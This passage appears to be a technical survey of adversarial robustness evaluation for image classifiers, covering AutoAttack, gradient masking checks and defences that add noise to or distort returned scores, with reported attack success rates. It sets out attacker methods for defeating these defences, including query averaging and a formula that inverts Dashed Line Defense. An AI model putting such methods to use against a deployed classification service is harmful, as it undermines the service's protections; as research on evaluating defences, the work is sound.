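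Square Attack is part of AutoAttack because it fails in different circumstances from the gradient attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it, so one weak attack matters little as long as another works. Square Attack would be a poor test on its own. On one CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation bound of 0.02, robust accuracy was 88.6% under Square Attack and 0.01% under APGD-T.

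The AutoAttack results also show how well comparison with a black-box attack detects a failing gradient attack. On nine of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks tested at a bound of about 0.031, robust accuracy was at least 10 percentage points higher under APGD-CE than under the four attacks combined. Square Attack left lower robust accuracy than APGD-CE on seven of those nine networks and on none of the other 19. A better result from Square Attack was therefore a reliable sign that APGD-CE was failing, but the lack of one was weaker evidence that APGD-CE was working. On one of the two networks that the comparison missed, robust accuracy was 59.1% under APGD-CE and 64.2% under Square Attack, as would be expected if APGD-CE were working, but only 29.4% under the full set of attacks.

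The choice of black-box attack also matters when testing for gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) looks for masking by comparing gradient attacks with SPSA, which estimates gradients by finite differences. Its claim that black-box attacks are unaffected by masking is too strong for a finite-difference attack.

### The check in 2025 and 2026

Evaluations still rely on this check, usually by running AutoAttack. Bunzel describes AutoAttack as widely accepted, and both *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) use it to measure robustness. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses the name AutoAttack for only the two APGD attacks and runs Square Attack separately as a test that doesn't use gradients.

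*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that Square Attack was weaker than every gradient attack on its networks, and treats this as evidence against gradient masking. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same test as part of the checklist from Athalye and colleagues.

Another item on that checklist is to remove the perturbation bound, since an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tried this on classifiers that read marks on ballots. One iterative gradient attack still left 16% robust accuracy, so the attack was clearly failing. *Auto-ART* (2026) says that even TRADES can mask its gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates, and calls the question of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving".

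Square Attack is least likely to reveal small overestimates of robustness, because it normally trails the gradient attacks by several points. MeanSparse, a 2024 defence, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, which can hide useful gradients. Its best CIFAR-10 network kept 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a modified APGD reduced this to 73.1%. The modified attack ran the network normally on the forward pass but replaced the suppression step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, a technique from Athalye and colleagues. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the same kind of attack lowered a MeanSparse network's robust accuracy from 44.8% to 42.3%.

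The correction changes the ranking on CIFAR-10. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures and names the MeanSparse network as the most robust, while RobustBench ranks it second.

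## Noisy, rounded or altered scores

All score-based attacks rely on small differences between the scores of similar images. A service can spoil these differences while leaving most or all of its labels unchanged.

### Noise in a measured slope

Suppose every loss value comes back with independent noise of standard deviation $s$. A symmetric finite difference subtracts two such values and divides by $2h$, so its error has standard deviation

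$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{2h} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,h}$$

With ZOO's step of 0.0001 and noise of 0.001, the error in the estimated slope is about 7. If the true slope is 0.5, the estimate has the right sign only 53% of the time. The attacker would have to repeat each pair of queries 200 times just to reduce the error to the size of the slope. A step of 0.01 reduces the error to 0.07 without extra queries, but the loss may curve over the longer distance.

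Random directions cope better because they change every value at once. If the gradient on Inception-v3 has length 1, the slope along a single pixel value is typically about 0.002, while the slope along an NES direction is about 1. At NES's probe distance of $\sigma = 0.001$, the same noise causes an error of 0.7. The noise gives each direction a random extra weight, which lengthens the estimate without turning it towards the gradient. To reach the same cosine similarity as without noise, the attacker needs more directions by a factor of

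$$1 + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2}$$

This is 1.5 in the example, and 51 if the noise is ten times larger.

### Rounding

Suppose the service adds no noise but rounds the loss to three decimals. With a slope of 0.5, ZOO's two values differ by 0.0001 before rounding. Nine times out of ten they round to the same number, and the measured slope is zero. Otherwise the rounded values differ by 0.001, and the measured slope is 5, ten times too steep. Repeating the queries doesn't help because the answers never change. Rounding affects NES less, because its two values typically differ by about 0.002 and its rounding errors vary from one direction to the next.

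Rounding can also hide a target class completely. Inception-v3 gave "grand piano" a score of 0.000006 on ZOO's bagel photograph. At three decimal places this rounds to zero, which has no logarithm, and the score would have to rise about 80-fold to round to 0.001.

### Wrong decisions in random search

Noise can make random search keep a harmful change or reject a helpful one, even though the method doesn't divide loss differences by a small step. These mistakes are less likely with large changes. With noise of 0.001 in each loss, random search rejects a change that lowers the loss by 0.001 about 24% of the time, but rejects one that lowers it by 0.005 only one time in 5,000.

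Noise also biases the remembered loss downward in attacks that keep the lowest loss seen so far, as Square Attack does. After 100 proposals that make no real difference, this loss will typically be 0.0025 too low, so the attack will reject most real improvements smaller than that. Querying the current image again before each comparison fixes this but doubles the number of queries.

When a service rounds its scores, an attack's rule for ties matters. If a change lowers the margin from 0.412 to 0.409 and the service returns two decimals, both values appear as 0.41. Square Attack rejects the change, while SignHunter keeps it but would also keep a change that raised the margin from 0.409 to 0.412.

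### Random Noise Defense

Random Noise Defense, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$ to every value of every image before classifying it. If the loss is linear, this adds noise of standard deviation $\nu\|g\|_2$ to the score. The gradient's length cancels in the formula above, and the factor becomes $1 + \nu^2/2\sigma^2$, so the defence's strength depends on the ratio of its noise to the attacker's step. Qin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a convergence bound for general losses.

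*Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives failure rates for NES on Inception-v3 with 10,000 queries and an L-infinity bound of 0.05.

| NES probe distance | No noise | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 13.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| 0.001 | 11.7% | 71.1% | 76.2% |
| 0.01 | 5.0% | 17.9% | 31.3% |

By the linear formula, noise of 0.01 multiplies the number of directions needed by 51 at a probe distance of 0.001 but only by 1.5 at 0.01, which fits the sharp drop in failures. The attacker can't lengthen the probe indefinitely, though, because even without any defence, increasing the distance from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

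The attacker's other option is to repeat each query and average the answers. This takes many queries, because averaging $M$ repeats divides the noise only by $\sqrt{M}$, so making the probe ten times longer helps as much as 100 repeats. At noise 0.02 and a probe distance of 0.001, ten repeats with ten times the query budget lowered NES's failure rate from 76.2% to 69.1%. With the budget fixed at 10,000 queries, ten repeats raised the failure rate to 78.1%, since the attack could take fewer steps. Averaging within the fixed budget helped Square Attack more, lowering its failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%.

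For random search, Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of a wrong decision. For small steps, they approximate this bound as $2\nu/\mu$, where $\nu$ is the size of the noise and $\mu$ is the attacker's step. The bound exceeds 1 when the noise is more than half the step, so it is uninformative in the cases where the defence should work. *Dashed Line Defense* similarly objects that a defence needs lower bounds and this theory gives only upper bounds. On a linear loss with normally distributed proposals, the exact probability is $\arctan(\sqrt{2}\,\nu/\mu)/\pi$, which is 30% when the noise equals the step and 48% when it is ten times the step.

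The defence also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 74.9% to 73.0% at noise 0.02. But the failure rates may understate the protection, because Qin and colleagues count a success as soon as the observed loss is negative, which can happen by chance. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* instead requires an image to fool a randomized model most of the time.

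### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by one random factor, redrawn for each query, and leave the image unchanged. A positive factor preserves the order of the classes, so accuracy doesn't change, but the stated confidence becomes less reliable. They tested two ranges of factors, 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50, with 10,000 queries and a bound of 0.05.

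| Attack | No defence | Random Noise Defense, 0.02 | Scaling, 0.5–10 | Scaling, 0.5–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 83.8% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandit attack | 99.6% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 75.5% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 67.6% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

With the wide range, Square Attack's successes took 14 queries on average, so it usually succeeded early or not at all. In a CIFAR-10 test, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries raised its success rate only from 44.5% to 46.2%. The more likely explanation is that one unusually small factor produces a very low margin, after which the attack rejects almost every later candidate. Dashtbani and colleagues instead take the small increase as a sign of genuine robustness.

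Averaging helps the attacker but requires more queries. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ten repeats per step raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% with the narrow range and from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wide one. In another test with 25 repeats, the rates were 62.5% with the narrow range and 75.7% with the wide one, so a wider range doesn't reliably protect against averaging. The successful attacks against the wide range took 889 queries on average, compared with 115 on the undefended network.

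An attacker should be able to remove the factor without repeating queries by using AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio as the loss, because multiplying all the logits by one factor leaves that ratio unchanged. Dashtbani and colleagues tested only averaging against their defence. In their threat model the service returns the scaled logits, so the attacker can compute the ratio from a single query. If the service returned probabilities instead, a factor in the hundreds would often make the lower ones round to zero, and the attacker would have to keep querying until the factor was smaller.

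### Curves that mislead the search

A service can also alter its scores by a fixed rule. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced AAA, which divides the range of logit margins into intervals and reverses the slope within each. The service then usually returns a higher margin for an image that is closer to being misclassified. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, a CIFAR-10 network had 80.6% accuracy with this defence and 0.1% without it.

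An attacker can respond by searching for higher margins instead. In a test with 100 queries, this cut the defended model's accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3%. A second version of the defense replaces the reversed slopes with a smooth wave, and the same method lowered its accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.4%. Dashtbani and colleagues then made Square Attack switch direction whenever it got stuck. Against the wave, its success rate on a CIFAR-10 network rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, while the mean number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946.

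Dashed Line Defense aims to block both directions. It also divides the margin $L$ into intervals of width $\tau$, but cuts each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two rules. For an interval starting at $b$, the service returns one of

$$b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad b + h\tau - h(L-b)$$

where $h$ is now a constant between 0 and 1. With the tested values, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true margin of 5.0 returns 0.30, one of 4.9 returns 5.23 and one of 4.5 returns 0.45. An attacker who has seen 0.30 will reject both improvements.

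The test used Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. It included the standard attack and versions that reverse direction when stuck, accept worse images half the time, or accept them with a probability that falls over time (simulated annealing). The table gives WideResNet-50's remaining accuracy.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Random Noise Defense, 0.02 | AAA, reversed slopes | AAA, wave | Dashed Line |
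|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepting half of worse images | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%. But the attack used to measure it was weak, leaving even the undefended network at 58.1%, so a better adaptive attack could lower accuracy much further. The paper tests only Square Attack, which it calls the strongest in *BlackboxBench*, although that benchmark ranks MCG higher.

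There is also a more direct reply. Within an interval, the rising rule always returns at least $b + h\tau$ and the falling rule at most that. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore tell which rule produced a reading $r$, and recover the true margin:

$$L = b + \frac{r - b - h\tau}{1-h} \ \text{ if } r \ge b + h\tau, \qquad L = b + \frac{b + h\tau - r}{h} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $b$ is $r$ rounded down to a multiple of $\tau$. The reading of 0.30 lies below 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. This inversion takes no extra queries and also works if the service picks the rule at random. *Dashed Line Defense* states that the attacker can't tell the two rules apart, and doesn't test the inversion. An attacker who doesn't know the two constants would need extra queries to estimate them.

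The paper's theorem says the standard attack succeeds with probability at most $p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$, where $p$ is the probability that a randomized version uses the rising rule and $\epsilon$ is the most one proposal can change the margin. With $p = 0.5$, this bound is 0.05% for $\epsilon = 0.5$ but 50% for $\epsilon = 3$, so it guarantees little protection against large steps.

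### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues' defence uses the classifier's own gradients. For each query, it searches for scores that keep the same top class but would give the margin a gradient pointing away from the true gradient. This adds about 15% to the running time. It also changes the scores more than Random Logit Scaling does, with an average total change per image of 0.58 compared with 0.33.

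Each attack had a budget of 1,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an L-infinity bound of 0.05, Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7% and SignHunter's from 99.0% to 14.5%. The bandit attack's success rate fell from 98.0% to 28.1%, slightly less than under Random Logit Scaling, which reduced it to 25.1%. On ViT-B/16, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of photographs, compared with 26.7% under AAA.

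Averaging repeated queries does not help against this defence, because the same image always gets the same scores. Ten repeats per step only used up the query budget, and Square Attack's success rate on ViT-B/16 fell from 33.8% to 24.0%. The direction-switching attack reached 30.1%, which Javeri and colleagues report as the worst case, although the plain attack's 33.8% was higher. The defence still held up better than Random Logit Scaling and AAA, against which the stronger of the two adaptive attacks reached 36.2% and 40.5%.

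Javeri and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They measured an average angle of 25° to 28° between the misleading gradient and the true one during attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images. By their theorem, an angle of 27° makes a random search with small steps decide wrongly about 15% of the time, which seems too rare to stop most attacks. Since the defence solves a new optimization problem for every image, the scores may also jump between nearly identical images. Averaging the scores of slightly different copies of an image would smooth out such jumps, but Javeri and colleagues averaged only over identical copies.
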